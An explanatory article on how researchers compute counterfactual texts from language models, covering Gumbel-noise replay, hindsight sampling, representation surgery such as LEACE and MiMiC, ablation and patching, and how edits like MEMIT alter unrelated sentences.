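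In the arrival picture of the Gumbel-max trick, "Lyra", "Maeve" and "she" all arrive at the same rate, and we know that "Lyra" came before "she". "Maeve" is equally likely to have come before both, between them or after both. In the last case, the replay would produce "she" instead of the name. This would happen one time in three, even though the model has the same associations with both names. Once "she" has replaced the name, every later token has a different context, and small differences can build up into a different plot.

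Changing the ship's name gives better evidence of sensitivity. When Chatzi and colleagues renamed it the "Cyclone's Rage", the replay matched the original up to a chest of "glittering gold". The original then mentions jewels, while the replay continues with "coins", although the ship's name has no obvious relevance at that point in the sentence. In the replay, a rival captain then appears and defeats Lyra.

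They made two other small edits. Replacing "sea" with "blue" turned "she had" into "she'd" almost at once. The next 34 words matched the original, and then the story turned toward a reunion with a lost love. Deleting "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words, where the captain is "lost at sea" instead of haunted by regret.

Each replay produces one text from one model. It shows how this story would have gone with the name changed and the noise kept the same, but not whether captains called Maeve tend to get happier endings. Testing that would take many stories under each name, which could be sampled with fresh noise.

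### Measuring the similarity

To find out how much text usually stays the same after an edit, Chatzi and colleagues took 2,000 prompts from LMSYS Chat 1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and language models. They told both models to keep their replies short. They then replaced one random token in the first half of each reply and, in a separate test, one in the second half. They chose each replacement by setting the original token's probability to zero and drawing from the most probable remaining tokens, using top-p sampling with p at 0.9, so the new token was usually plausible.

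They regenerated everything after the replaced token, both with fresh noise and with the original noise, and compared each result with the original continuation. They measured the edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tokens into the other. They normalised it for length, so identical texts score 0 and texts with nothing in common score 1. Each average covers 4,000 edited replies.

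Replayed noise gave lower edit distances than fresh noise for both models, and the advantage also appeared with top-p and top-k sampling. The advantage seems to have been moderate. In the first version of the paper, which covers only Llama, Chatzi and colleagues plot the average distances on a scale from 0.45 to 0.70. If the curves stay within that scale, the gap between the methods was at most about 0.25, and even the replayed continuations differed from the originals by about 0.45 or more. Replacing one token often changes much of a short reply, even when the noise is replayed.

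They varied the temperature between 0 and 1. With the temperature fixed at 0.6, they also varied p between 0.75 and 1, and k between 1 and 100,000. At a temperature of zero, or with k at 1, the model always picks the most probable token. The noise then has no effect, so replaying it gives the same text as drawing fresh noise, and any difference from the original comes from the edit alone. At higher temperatures, fresh noise adds differences of its own, and replaying the original noise removes some of them.

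Llama's continuations stayed closer to the originals than Ministral's under both methods. This was true even with fresh noise, so replay can't be the whole explanation. Llama may concentrate more of its probability on a few tokens. Chatzi and colleagues leave open whether such edits change the output of larger models less, and results from two 2024 models aren't enough to settle that.

The edit distance also doesn't measure changes in meaning. A reply that gains a single "not" scores as nearly identical, and a paraphrase can score as very different.

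### A sampler without stability

Chatzi and colleagues repeated the test on Llama with inverse transform sampling, the method of stacked intervals, which does not guarantee counterfactual stability. Replaying the same random numbers still produced text closer to the original than drawing new ones did, but replaying Gumbel noise produced text that was closer still.

Suppose that, in a large vocabulary, a token with probability 0.02 occupies the interval from 0.60 to 0.62, and an edit moves 0.02 of probability from tokens later in the order to tokens earlier in it. The token's own probability is unchanged, but its interval now runs from 0.62 to 0.64, so no random number that selected it before will select it again. Under Gumbel-max, the token would have a 98 per cent chance of staying selected, according to a formula that Lorberbom and colleagues proved. A convenient order can prevent such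 changes, but the order of a model's vocabulary is unrelated to which probabilities rise or fall together.

### Trimming the list of tokens

Top-k and top-p sampling are easy to add to the algorithm, but Chatzi and colleagues point out that it then loses its general guarantee of stability. This happens because a token excluded from sampling before the edit can be allowed after it.

For example, suppose "waves" has probability 0.5, "sea" 0.3 and "sky" 0.2, and the sampler keeps only the top two and draws "sea". An edit changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so the top two are now "sea" and "sky". The probability of "sea" has doubled and that of "sky" has grown by half, so stability should prevent "sea" from changing to "sky". But "sky" was excluded from the first draw, so its noise may have been high enough to win, and it now beats "sea" in about 16 per cent of such cases. Without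 trimming, this could never happen, because noise that high would have made "sky" win the original draw.

The violation occurs only when comparing the network's full probabilities. With the trimmed and rescaled probabilities, "sky" rises from zero, which counts as an infinitely large increase, so the change is allowed. The usual proof still covers tokens that were on the list both times, which may be why trimming did not remove the advantage of replay in the similarity tests.

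### When the words move to new positions

Each noise value is tied to a position in the text, and the algorithm cannot match words in the replay to their counterparts in the original. Suppose the original continuation is "The ship sailed home," and an earlier edit raises the probability of "old" enough that the replay selects it instead of "ship" at the second position.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
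|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original word, selected with this position's noise | The | ship | sailed | home | . | |
| Word now due at this position | The | old | ship | sailed | home | . |

Suppose the original probabilities at position 2 were 0.3 for "ship" and 0.7 for "vessel", and "ship" won because its noise was high. In the replay, the same choice comes up at position 3 with the same probabilities. But position 3 has its own Gumbel number for each word, so "ship" now wins only about 30 per cent of the time, as it would with fresh noise. If the noise had moved with the word, "ship" would have won again. "Sailed" still has the noise that helped it win at position 3 in the original. This doesn't matter much because "sailed" is so improbable after "The old", but a common word such as "and" might win in the wrong place because of its old noise.

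The shift happens when the regenerated part gains or loses a token. The edit itself doesn't cause it, because the algorithm replaces the whole beginning of the text in one step, however many tokens the new version has, and continues with the noise for the next position. Deleting "trusty" therefore left the noise lined up with the rest of the story. "She had" and "she'd" take up the same number of tokens, which helps explain how the story with "blue" could match the original for another 34 words. In Maeve's story, "its shimmering shores" is two words shorter than "the island on the horizon", so most later words were probably sampled with noise that had belonged to different words. This shift may have contributed as much to the happy ending as her name did.

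Short examples can hide the problem. In a 2025 tutorial from MPI-SWS, where Chatzi and colleagues work, a version of the favourite colour example changes blue to green and the sea to trees, and every word keeps its position. When words shift position in a longer text, the replay is still what this sampler would have produced with this noise, but it makes the effect of the edit itself look larger than it is. Such shifts presumably account for some of the edit distance that remained in the tests on LMSYS prompts.

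Researchers who simulate epidemics have the same difficulty. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, describe how misaligned random numbers can hide small differences between two runs. Their method removes the misalignment, and in some applications cuts the number of runs needed for a given precision more than tenfold. The random numbers can be matched by person, because a simulated person can keep the same identity in both runs. Words have no such identity, so any rule for matching them would become part of the assumed mechanism.

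In *Waste Not, Want Not*, De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025) make the noise depend less on position. They start with one set of Gumbel numbers for the whole vocabulary and share it among all the replies they want to keep similar. After each draw, they replace the chosen token's number and reuse rescaled versions of the others. A token with high noise at one position therefore tends to have high noise at the next, so an inserted word disrupts the later text less. Rescaling can keep the probabilities right because waiting times of this kind are memoryless. If no professor has arrived when the first student reaches the poster, the remaining wait for a professor has the same distribution as a new wait.

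De Mijolla and colleagues aimed for consistent answers to similar prompts, and they report improvements of up to 10 per cent over standard sampling on tests of meaning and style. Their method doesn't match individual words, though, and it can't fix the replay of a text already sampled with independent noise at each position. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026), a method for rewriting student essays, still replays the noise position by position and draws new noise once the rewritten essay is longer than the original.

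## Changing gender in a biography: representation surgery and ablation

In the story about the captain, the intervention changed a word. Some properties of a text, such as the gender of a biography's subject, are hard to change that way. A name or a pronoun can indicate that the subject is a woman, but so can the jobs, hobbies and adjectives in the text, and nobody can list all of these cues. Researchers who want to change gender itself therefore often intervene on the model's activations.

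Suppose a model receives the prompt "Mr Keller is a professor of chemistry." and samples the continuation "He studied in Vienna and leads a team of twelve." How would the biography have continued if the model had treated Keller as a woman? Representation surgery changes the model's activations to remove a concept, such as gender, or give it a different value. Ablation removes or replaces the contribution of one component of the network.

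### Erasing gender

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, work out the mathematics of erasing or changing a concept. They treat an activation as a list of numbers h and consider affine changes, which have the form h′ = Wh + b. To find W and b, a researcher runs many biographies of men and women through the model and records the activations at one layer. For example, if one of the numbers averages 3 for men and 1 for women, and there are equally many biographies of each, its overall average is 2.

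Erasure aims to make gender unrecoverable for any linear classifier, meaning one that only weights the numbers and adds them up. This happens exactly when both groups have the same average activation. Setting every activation to zero would achieve it, but would destroy everything else too. LEACE, a method that Nora Belrose and others published in 2023, instead finds the affine change that equalises the averages while altering the activations as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance. For a concept with two values, the solution reduces to

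h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Here μ is the average activation over everyone, and δ is the men's average minus the women's. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each number in the activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The fraction measures how far the activation lies toward the men's side, and the formula subtracts that multiple of δ. The fraction is exactly 1 larger for the men's average than for the women's, so the formula moves both averages to the same point. The formula is a projection because applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once.

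The covariance matrix matters because the numbers that encode gender also encode other information. Suppose a second number reflects how formal the biography is and averages zero for both groups, and each extra unit of it goes with an extra 0.4 on the first number. In Keller's activation, the first number is 3.6 and the second is 1. A cruder projection would set the first number to 2 for everybody. LEACE sets Keller's to 2.4, the value predicted from the formality of his biography alone, and so preserves some information unrelated to gender.

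Erasure removes evidence of Keller's gender but does not change it to female. The model still has to choose a pronoun, now with less information. Singh and colleagues make the same point about toxic language, where a model that can no longer distinguish toxic text from harmless text might even produce more of it. Erasure also removes only what a linear classifier could find, so the later layers of the network, which are not linear, may still recover gender from more complicated patterns.

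### Moving men's activations to where women's are

One can change gender instead of erasing it by moving the men's activations and leaving the women's alone. Singh and colleagues prove that the smallest affine change that gives both groups the same average adds the same vector, the women's average minus the men's, to every man's activation. This changes Keller's 3.6 to 1.6. Researchers were already steering models by adding such vectors, and the proof gave them a justification.

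The groups may also differ in how much their activations vary. MiMiC, short for "Minimally Modified Counterfactuals", matches both the average and the covariance. With m for men and f for women, the map is

h′ = μ_f + W(h − μ_m)

W = Σ_m^(−½) (Σ_m^(½) Σ_f Σ_m^(½))^(½) Σ_m^(−½)

where the power ½ stands for a matrix square root. The new activations have covariance WΣ_mW. When we write this out, the factors around the Σ_m in the middle cancel it, the two large square roots multiply to give Σ_m^(½) Σ_f Σ_m^(½), and the outer factors cancel what surrounds Σ_f. The result is Σ_f, as required. For a single number, W is just the women's standard deviation divided by the men's. If these are 0.5 and 1, Keller's value, which lies 0.6 above the men's average, moves to 0.3 above the women's average, or 1.3.

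If both groups follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, this map turns one distribution into the other while moving the points as little as possible on average. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) uses the same mathematics to explain why adding a steering vector is enough when the two groups have equal covariances, but the full map is needed when the covariances differ substantially. *MidSteer* (2026) uses a more general condition, that the altered activations must vary with one concept as the original ones varied with another.

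To compare the methods, Singh and colleagues used short biographies from the web, labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. They trained a classifier to predict the profession from the activations, and measured the difference in its accuracy between men and women in the same profession. With Llama 2 7B, this gap was 0.143 without intervention. It barely changed with erasure (0.133) or a steering vector (0.139), but fell to 0.085 with MiMiC, while overall accuracy dropped from 78.6 to 78.3 per cent. With GPT-2, all three methods reduced the gap, and MiMiC reduced it most. MiMiC also broke up clusters of same-gender biographies. Afterwards, about 52 per cent of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, the rate expected by chance in that dataset.

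These tests concern classifiers that read activations. Generating text is harder, because the map has to act at every step. When Singh and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 Large less toxic, MiMiC reduced the share of toxic continuations from 25 to 9 per cent and a steering vector reduced it to 16 per cent, but several established methods did better. They suggest that one reason is that they fitted the map to the last token of complete sentences but applied it in the middle of unfinished ones. The text also became somewhat less predictable to a larger model, which suggests a loss of fluency.

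The map also depends on which biographies go into the two groups. If more of the women are nurses and more of the men are surgeons, the difference between the averages will reflect profession as well as gender. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted MiMiC to GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B using 15,000 pairs of biographies, all of professors. This removes differences between professions from the map, though male and female professors may still differ in their fields or seniority.

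An earlier method, from *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), splits an activation into a part that carries a grammatical feature and a remainder that doesn't. It then sets the feature part to either of two values and leaves the remainder unchanged. If the model's predictions shift as English grammar requires, that is evidence that the model uses the feature. The altered activations are counterfactual too, but the method only changes predictions and doesn't produce a text.

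### Ablation and patching

Representation surgery starts from a concept and looks for it in the activations. Ablation starts from a component, such as a neuron or an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text), and tests whether a behaviour depends on it. There are several ways to replace the component's output:

- zero ablation sets it to zero;
- mean ablation sets it to its average over many texts;
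- resampling ablation takes its value from some other, unrelated text;
- activation patching takes its value from a text chosen to differ in one respect.

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) considers zero ablation poorly motivated unless zero is the component's normal resting value. An average can be artificial too. Mueller cites Neel Nanda's example of two neurons whose activations always lie on a circle. Their average is the centre of the circle, a combination the neurons never produce.

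Patching avoids this by taking a value that the component really has in another text. To find out whether a particular attention head carries Keller's gender, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Run the "Mr Keller" prompt and record the difference between the logits of "He" and "She".
2. Run the same prompt with "Ms" and save the output of the head.
3. Run the "Mr" prompt again, but replace the head's output with the saved one and let the rest of the network compute as usual.
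4. Measure how far the difference between the two logits has moved.

The size of that movement is the head's indirect effect. Repeating the procedure for every head shows which ones matter to the choice of pronoun.

The table applies each technique to Keller's value of 3.6, as if the activation were just this one number. The values for resampling and patching are invented.

| Technique | New value | What a researcher can learn |
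|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 2 | What the model does when no linear trace of gender remains |
| Steering vector | 1.6 | What it does when the activation shifts by the average difference between the groups |
| MiMiC | 1.3 | What it does when the activation takes the matching place among women's activations |
| Zero ablation | 0 | What it does without the component's output |
| Mean ablation | 2 | What it does when the component carries nothing specific to this text |
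| Resampling ablation | 2.7, from a random biography | What it does when the component carries information about someone else |
| Activation patching | 1.2, from the "Ms Keller" prompt | Whether this component carries the difference between the two prompts |

### Turning altered activations back into text

Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, translate altered activations back into text to show what the change means in words, which none of these operations shows directly. They start with an encoder, a network that turns a whole biography into one list of numbers, and apply erasure or MiMiC to the list. A second network, the inverter, then searches for a text that the encoder would turn into the altered list. It guesses a text, encodes it, compares the result with the altered list and revises the text, for up to 20 rounds.

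Native English speakers judged the results for biographies of up to 64 tokens, giving 100 judgements for each method and direction. When MiMiC moved men's biographies toward women's, the share that read as biographies of women rose from 10 to 86 per cent. In the opposite direction, the share that read as biographies of men rose from 3 to 82 per cent.

Avitan and colleagues describe the outcomes of erasure as mixed. After erasure, 66 per cent of the biographies that had been about women read as male, as did 64 per cent of those that had been about men, so the original gender apparently made almost no difference. But very few of the texts read as neutral, because the inverter still has to write "he" or "she", and it seems to write "he" about two thirds of the time when it has no information about gender.

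The words that became more or less common suggest what else is correlated with gender in the encoder. When biographies were changed from male to female, "happy", "colleagues" and "maternal" became more frequent, and "enterprise" and "hardware" less frequent. "Dr." often turned into "Ms". In one example, a paediatrician certified by the American Board of Pediatrics became a woman certified by an academy of nurse practitioners. The comparison text in this case had also been through the inverter, but without surgery, so inversion alone doesn't explain the change. The surgery didn't always work, and a nurse called Naomi was still "she" after the change from female to male.

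The evidence that the texts remained well written is weaker than Avitan and colleagues suggest. They tested whether judges preferred the original in more than half of all cases, and counted "same" as not preferring it. By this test, erasing gender from women's biographies did no significant harm to readability, although 55 judgements favoured the original and only 16 the altered version. Changes from female to male did significant harm even by this test. Judgements of MiMiC's changes from male to female were about evenly split.

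The inverter causes some of the damage, because it changes dates and places even when the activation is unaltered. A profession classifier trained on texts that had only been through the inverter reached 81.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.4 per cent for the original biographies. Adding altered biographies to the originals as extra training data worked better, reducing the gap between men and women from 14.3 to 12.1 percentage points with MiMiC and to 10.6 with MiMiC+, a version that pushes activations further toward the target group. Deleting pronouns and other signs of gender reduced the gap to 11.2, which is better than MiMiC but not as good as MiMiC+, whose texts overuse stereotypes.

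For Keller, this method would start from the finished biography and return a text whose encoding resembles that of a woman's biography. The encoder didn't write the original, which may not even come from a language model. So the result shows how the surgery changes the text, but not what the model that wrote Keller's biography would have written instead.

### Which text would have resulted

Surgery and ablation can give us counterfactual logits without any sampling noise, because a network computes its logits deterministically. If we patch a head while the model reads the "Mr Keller" prompt, we get exactly the logits the model would have computed for that prompt with the head's output changed. Ravfogel and colleagues present surgery as an intervention that doesn't by itself yield counterfactual texts. This can give the impression that surgery and ablation stop at the second of Pearl's levels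 while noise replay reaches the third, but surgery and ablation also reach the third level for logits.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so if the original biography came from greedy decoding, decoding greedily after the surgery also gives its counterfactual. Ravfogel and colleagues object that researchers often decode greedily after an intervention and that this doesn't give the counterfactual of an observed text. They are right when the model sampled the text.

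Suppose the first word of Keller's continuation before the surgery is "He" with probability 0.7, "She" with 0.1 and "The" with 0.2, and the surgery swaps the probabilities of "He" and "She". The table gives the probability of each word after the surgery when words are drawn using Gumbel noise. In the last two rows, the original word is the only evidence about the noise.

| After the surgery | He | She | The |
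|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling with fresh noise | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Same noise, if the original word was "He" | 14% | 75% | 11% |
| Same noise, if the original word was "The" | 0% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

Greedy decoding produces "She" as the first word, regardless of the original one. Reusing the original noise would most likely keep "The" in a biography that began with it, because noise that raised "The" above a high-scoring "He" often raises it above a high-scoring "She" too.

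MiMiC intervenes on the model, and reusing a text's original sampling noise makes the altered model's output the counterfactual of that text. Ravfogel and colleagues combine the two and use the resulting counterfactuals to measure how much MiMiC and other edits alter sentences unrelated to the edit's target.

The combined answer still shows how Keller's biography would have continued if MiMiC had been altering the model's activations. It shows how the biography would have continued for a woman only if MiMiC changes everything the model associates with gender and leaves everything else, including the profession, unchanged.

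### Activations that no text produces

Surgery and ablation can put a network into a state it never reaches on its own, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point outside the disc, about 1.4 radii from the centre. They prove that, for every shape except a box aligned with the axes, some replacements of coordinates produce a point outside the shape. On real networks, they found that three common techniques, including adding the difference between two averages, each produced activations further from the natural ones than ordinary variation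 would explain.

They then built a small network in which this leads to a wrong conclusion. It takes four numbers and classifies them as A or B. The natural A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Each of the three hidden units computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if it is negative. The network classifies the input as A if any unit's output is positive. For natural A inputs, either the first or the second unit has a positive output. The third unit adds the first two numbers and subtracts the other two, so it outputs zero for all four natural inputs.

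The difference between the two averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), whose fourth number is negative, unlike in any natural input. The first two units stay inactive, but the third computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the network outputs A. The steering vector appears to work, but it does so through a unit that doesn't contribute when the network classifies a real A.

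Such a change can also have effects that a test misses. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third possible answer, C, and a number that comes from the context. With the steering vector added, the network answered A when this number was below 0.75 and C when it was above. Without the vector, the network could answer C only if the number exceeded 1. A researcher who tried only contexts with low values would consider the intervention safe.

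An unnatural activation doesn't affect the output if later layers ignore the direction in which it is unusual. Grant and colleagues say that whether it does harm depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. MiMiC should be less prone to the problem than a plain steering vector because it also matches the covariance, but two groups of activations with equal averages and covariances can still have very different shapes. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem in another method, which swaps learned directions between inputs, by penalizing altered activations that were far from natural ones. In an artificial task, this cut the distance from natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. They have no general test for harmful cases, and acknowledge that activations close to natural ones can still activate an unused pathway.

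Noise replay doesn't cause this problem, because the noise enters after the network has computed its logits. When the intervention is a new prompt or a replaced word, the network computes every activation from an actual text, though the text may be unusual. When the intervention is MiMiC, whatever it does to the activations carries over into the replay. This is a flaw if the replay is used as evidence of how the original model treats women, but not for someone who plans to use the steered model, since the replay correctly shows what that model would have written.

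### Causes hidden by a backup

Patching can also miss components that matter. Mueller explains this with an example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If a cause is something the effect could not have happened without, neither throw caused the bottle to break. Similarly, if two attention heads both carry Keller's gender, and either is enough for the model to choose "He", patching only one of them will change little.

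In a related case, one component is normally inactive and takes over only when another fails. Other researchers have found this in real language models and use the terms "backup heads" and "the Hydra effect" for it. Ablating only the main head understates its importance, because the backup makes up for some of the loss. The researcher can detect the backup only by ablating it as well.

Testing all combinations of components would solve the problem, but there are far too many. Mueller recommends using more varied texts and testing in both directions, by removing a component's signal where it is present and inserting it where it is absent. Mueller argues that accepting a few missed components to keep the search manageable could mean repeatedly missing the same kinds of information, because some kinds may be stored redundantly more often than others. Effects in a network are arguably matters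 of degree, so a redundant component should still show a small effect. Mueller agrees that contributions usually add up, and that as of 2024 nobody had shown fully redundant simultaneous causes in a large language model. But researchers commonly discard effects below a threshold, and redundant components are likely to fall below it.

Another difficulty is that causation isn't always transitive. If a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives, the boulder made the hiker duck and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Similarly, one head can affect a second, and the second can affect the pronoun, without the first affecting the pronoun.

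Mueller leaves open how far all this applies to methods such as erasure. MiMiC changes all the activations at a layer, so it is less likely than patching a single head to leave an untouched copy of the same information in that layer. But information that survives in a form the map doesn't capture could still have the same effect as a backup.

If a backup head takes over after an ablation, it also does so in the noise replay, so the replay correctly produces the text the ablated model would have written. But if that text is unchanged, it doesn't follow that the ablated head normally does nothing. Redundancy in the prompt can mislead in the same way. If a prompt contains both "Mr" and "his", changing only "Mr" may leave the biography as it was, even though the model responds to both words.

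Replay can hide an effect that patching would reveal. In the Keller example, the surgery made "She" seven times as probable, yet a biography that began with "The" would keep its first word in 62.5 per cent of cases. A researcher who compared only the two texts would often see no difference at that position, even though the logits differed greatly.

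## Moving the Louvre to Rome: what edits and steering do to a given sentence

Researchers can edit a language model so that it places the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. Ideally the edit changes only that fact and leaves unrelated sentences, such as one about moths, unchanged. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this by taking sentences the original model had written and computing what the edited model would have written with the same sampling noise. They did the same for steering and further training.

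They inferred the noise from the finished text with a method called hindsight sampling.

### Inferring the noise

At each position, the observed token must have had the largest sum of logit and noise. Many sets of noise values meet this condition, and hindsight sampling picks one of them at random, with the correct probabilities. A crude way to do this is to redraw the noise until it selects the observed token. For a token with probability 0.0001, this takes 10,000 attempts on average, and each attempt needs a Gumbel number for every token in the vocabulary.

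A direct method follows from the proof of the Gumbel-max trick. Write Z for the sum of exp(ℓⱼ) over the vocabulary. In the proof, the density for token i winning with a sum of x was exp(ℓᵢ − x) · exp(−Z · exp(−x)). We can rewrite this as

[exp(ℓᵢ) / Z] · [exp(log Z − x) · exp(−exp(log Z − x))]

The first bracket is the softmax probability of token i. The second is the density of a Gumbel number with log Z added to it. It doesn't depend on i, so the size of the winning sum is independent of which token wins. We can draw that size without using which token won.

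Once we have the winning sum, all we know about any other token is that its sum was smaller. Its sum is a Gumbel number plus its own logit, restricted to values below the winner's. The procedure at each position is therefore:

1. Draw the winning sum, y_w = log Z − log(−log V), where V is a random number between 0 and 1.
2. For every other token v, draw a separate random number Vᵥ and compute yᵥ = ℓᵥ − log(exp(ℓᵥ − y_w) − log Vᵥ).
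3. Subtract each token's logit from its sum to get its noise, uᵥ = yᵥ − ℓᵥ.

We get the formula in step 2 by inverting a probability. A Gumbel number shifted by ℓᵥ is below y with probability exp(−exp(ℓᵥ − y)). To condition on it being below y_w, we divide by exp(−exp(ℓᵥ − y_w)). We then set the result equal to Vᵥ and solve for y. Because −log Vᵥ is positive, the new sum is always smaller than the winning one.

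In the comparison with visitors arriving at a poster, the first visitor is the winning token, which arrives at the combined rate Z. Every other token arrives after an additional wait at its own rate, exp(ℓᵥ). Step 2 adds this wait to the winner's arrival time. McNichols and colleagues later found a variant of hindsight sampling that doesn't require computing Z.

The program can carry out the steps separately for each position, because the finished text fixes the context, and therefore the logits, at every position. To compute the counterfactual, it goes token by token, adding the inferred noise to the altered model's logits and choosing the token with the largest sum. If the counterfactual runs past the end of the original text, the program draws new noise for the extra positions.

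If the model has not changed, the replay reproduces the original text exactly, whatever noise the method inferred. The inferred noise always gives the observed token the largest sum at the first position, so the replay selects that token again. The context at the second position is therefore the same as before, and the same reasoning applies at every later position.

### A two-token example

Suppose a model can produce only two tokens, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and it produced A. An edit then lowers A's probability to 0.3 and raises B's to 0.7. The table shows two sets of noise that hindsight sampling could infer from the observed A. A's winning sum is the same in both, but B's sum differs.

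| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| A's sum before the edit | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| B's sum before the edit | −1.31 | −0.22 |
| A's noise | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| B's noise | −0.39 | 0.69 |
| A's sum after the edit | **−0.33** | −0.33 |
| B's sum after the edit | −0.75 | **0.34** |
| Counterfactual token | A | B |

Both sets are consistent with the observed token, but they give different counterfactuals. Over all possible sets, A is still chosen with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, by the same reasoning as for "green" in the favourite colour example.

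If the model had produced B, the counterfactual would always be B, because the edit raised B's probability. Averaging over both possible original outputs gives A with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is its probability in the edited model.

A text whose noise wasn't recorded therefore has many possible counterfactuals, and a single replay is one sample from them. This matters more when studying one particular sentence than when averaging over hundreds. If the original sampler used Gumbel-max, pairs of originals and replays have the same distribution whether the noise was saved or inferred.

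### Four ways to alter a model

Ravfogel and colleagues used two models, GPT2-XL from 2019 and Llama 3 8B from 2024, both small by current standards. They altered the models in four ways, only the first of which targets a single fact.

MEMIT is a method for editing facts in a model's weights. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced it in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). It extends ROME, an earlier method that inserts one fact into one layer. Both methods treat certain layers of the network as something like a lookup table. When the model reads "the Louvre", such a layer receives a list of numbers k, called the key, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights W. The result, Wk, is called the value, and later layers use it to predict words such as the name of the city. To edit the fact, the program first finds a new value m that makes "Rome" likely. It then changes W so that the old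 key leads to something close to the new value. For a single fact in a single layer, the formula that *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives for this change reduces to

Δ = (m − Wk) kᵀ (C + kkᵀ)⁻¹

Here C summarises how the keys from other text vary, so that the edit mostly avoids directions that other text uses heavily.

The same formula shows where side effects can come from. For any other key k′, the edit shifts the value in the same direction, m − Wk, multiplied by

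kᵀC⁻¹k′ / (1 + kᵀC⁻¹k)

Suppose that keys have only two numbers, that the Louvre's key is (1, 0), and that C has 0.25 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Louvre's value moves 80 per cent of the way to its target. Another text with the key (0.2, 1) gets 16 per cent of the shift that would take the Louvre's value all the way to its target, although that text may have nothing to do with museums. A key keeps its old value only if it has no overlap, in this sense, with the Louvre's key.

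Ravfogel and colleagues applied MEMIT to layer 13 of GPT2-XL. One edit changed the location of the Louvre to Rome, and another changed the habitat of koalas from Australia to New Zealand. They also tried MEMIT on Llama 3 8B but could not get the edits to work.

The second method, Honest Llama, comes from Kenneth Li and colleagues. It adds fixed vectors to the outputs of attention heads while the model is writing, to make its statements more truthful. The third is MiMiC, which Ravfogel and colleagues used to change gender from male to female. The last is instruction tuning, which trains a model further on demonstrations of following instructions. For this method, they compared Llama 3 8B with its published Instruct version.

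### Replaying sentences from Wikipedia

To measure side effects, Ravfogel and colleagues took the first five words of 500 randomly selected English Wikipedia sentences for each pair of models and had the original model continue them by up to 25 tokens. They then inferred the noise, replayed it in the altered model, and measured the edit distance between the two continuations, normalised for length. These openings rarely have anything to do with the Louvre or koalas, so a precise edit should leave nearly all the continuations unchanged.

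MEMIT changed the texts least, with an edit distance of 10 to 15 per cent for both edits. The paper also prints five randomly chosen pairs of texts for each altered model. The five original texts are the same for every altered version of GPT2-XL, so readers can compare the interventions directly.

| Opening | Louvre edit | Koala edit | Gender steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The film stars M. G." | Different actors | Unchanged | A mysterious man replaces the young son |
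| "Naarda plenirena is a species" | Unchanged | The species moves from Central America to Switzerland and Italy | Nearly the same range, then its colour instead of the origin of its name |
| "Sponsored by the American Federation" | Unchanged | Unchanged | A group's statement replaces a week of talks |
| "Since that election the Belfast" | Unchanged | Unchanged | Pressure comes from London instead of Brussels |
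| "It was also included on" | Unchanged | Unchanged | A different television programme |

Eight of the ten MEMIT replays match the original word for word, and the other two differ a great deal. This suggests that the edits change only a few sentences but change those substantially, a pattern that an average edit distance would hide. The paper's figure marks medians, however, and a median of 10 to 15 per cent would mean that more than half of the texts changed. Ten replays of five sentences are too few to establish whether the edits change most texts.

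The koala edit changed a sentence about where a species lives. The prompt for the edit was "Koalas are only found in New Zealand", and the replay adds that the species "is now found only in" part of a country. The edit seems to have spread to a related topic, which is a more specific problem than a general disturbance of the model's writing.

Gender steering changed all five GPT2-XL texts. In all 15 printed Llama pairs (five each for gender steering, Honest Llama and instruction tuning), the counterfactual text also differs from the original. Two features of the experiment make it hard to compare these Llama results with MEMIT's.

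The first is length. In all ten examples of steered Llama, the counterfactual is longer than the original. For example, one original about a moth has 23 words, and its gender-steered counterfactual has 38. Even if the first 23 words had matched, the 15 extra words would give an edit distance of 0.39 when divided by the longer length. The extra words also come from new noise rather than replayed noise. If Ravfogel and colleagues didn't cut the texts to equal length before comparing them, the distances for steering are too high.

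The other concerns Honest Llama. Ravfogel and colleagues downloaded a model called "honest_llama3_8B_instruct", so its makers probably added the steering to the instruction-tuned version. But the printed originals are the same as in the gender steering test, which used the plain version. If so, the replay would combine the effects of steering and instruction tuning, and couldn't show how much of the change came from steering.

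### Whether the differences are side effects

Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that even interventions meant to be minimal have considerable effects on unrelated text. Their method strongly supports part of this conclusion, because an unaltered model would score exactly zero, so every difference is due to the intervention.

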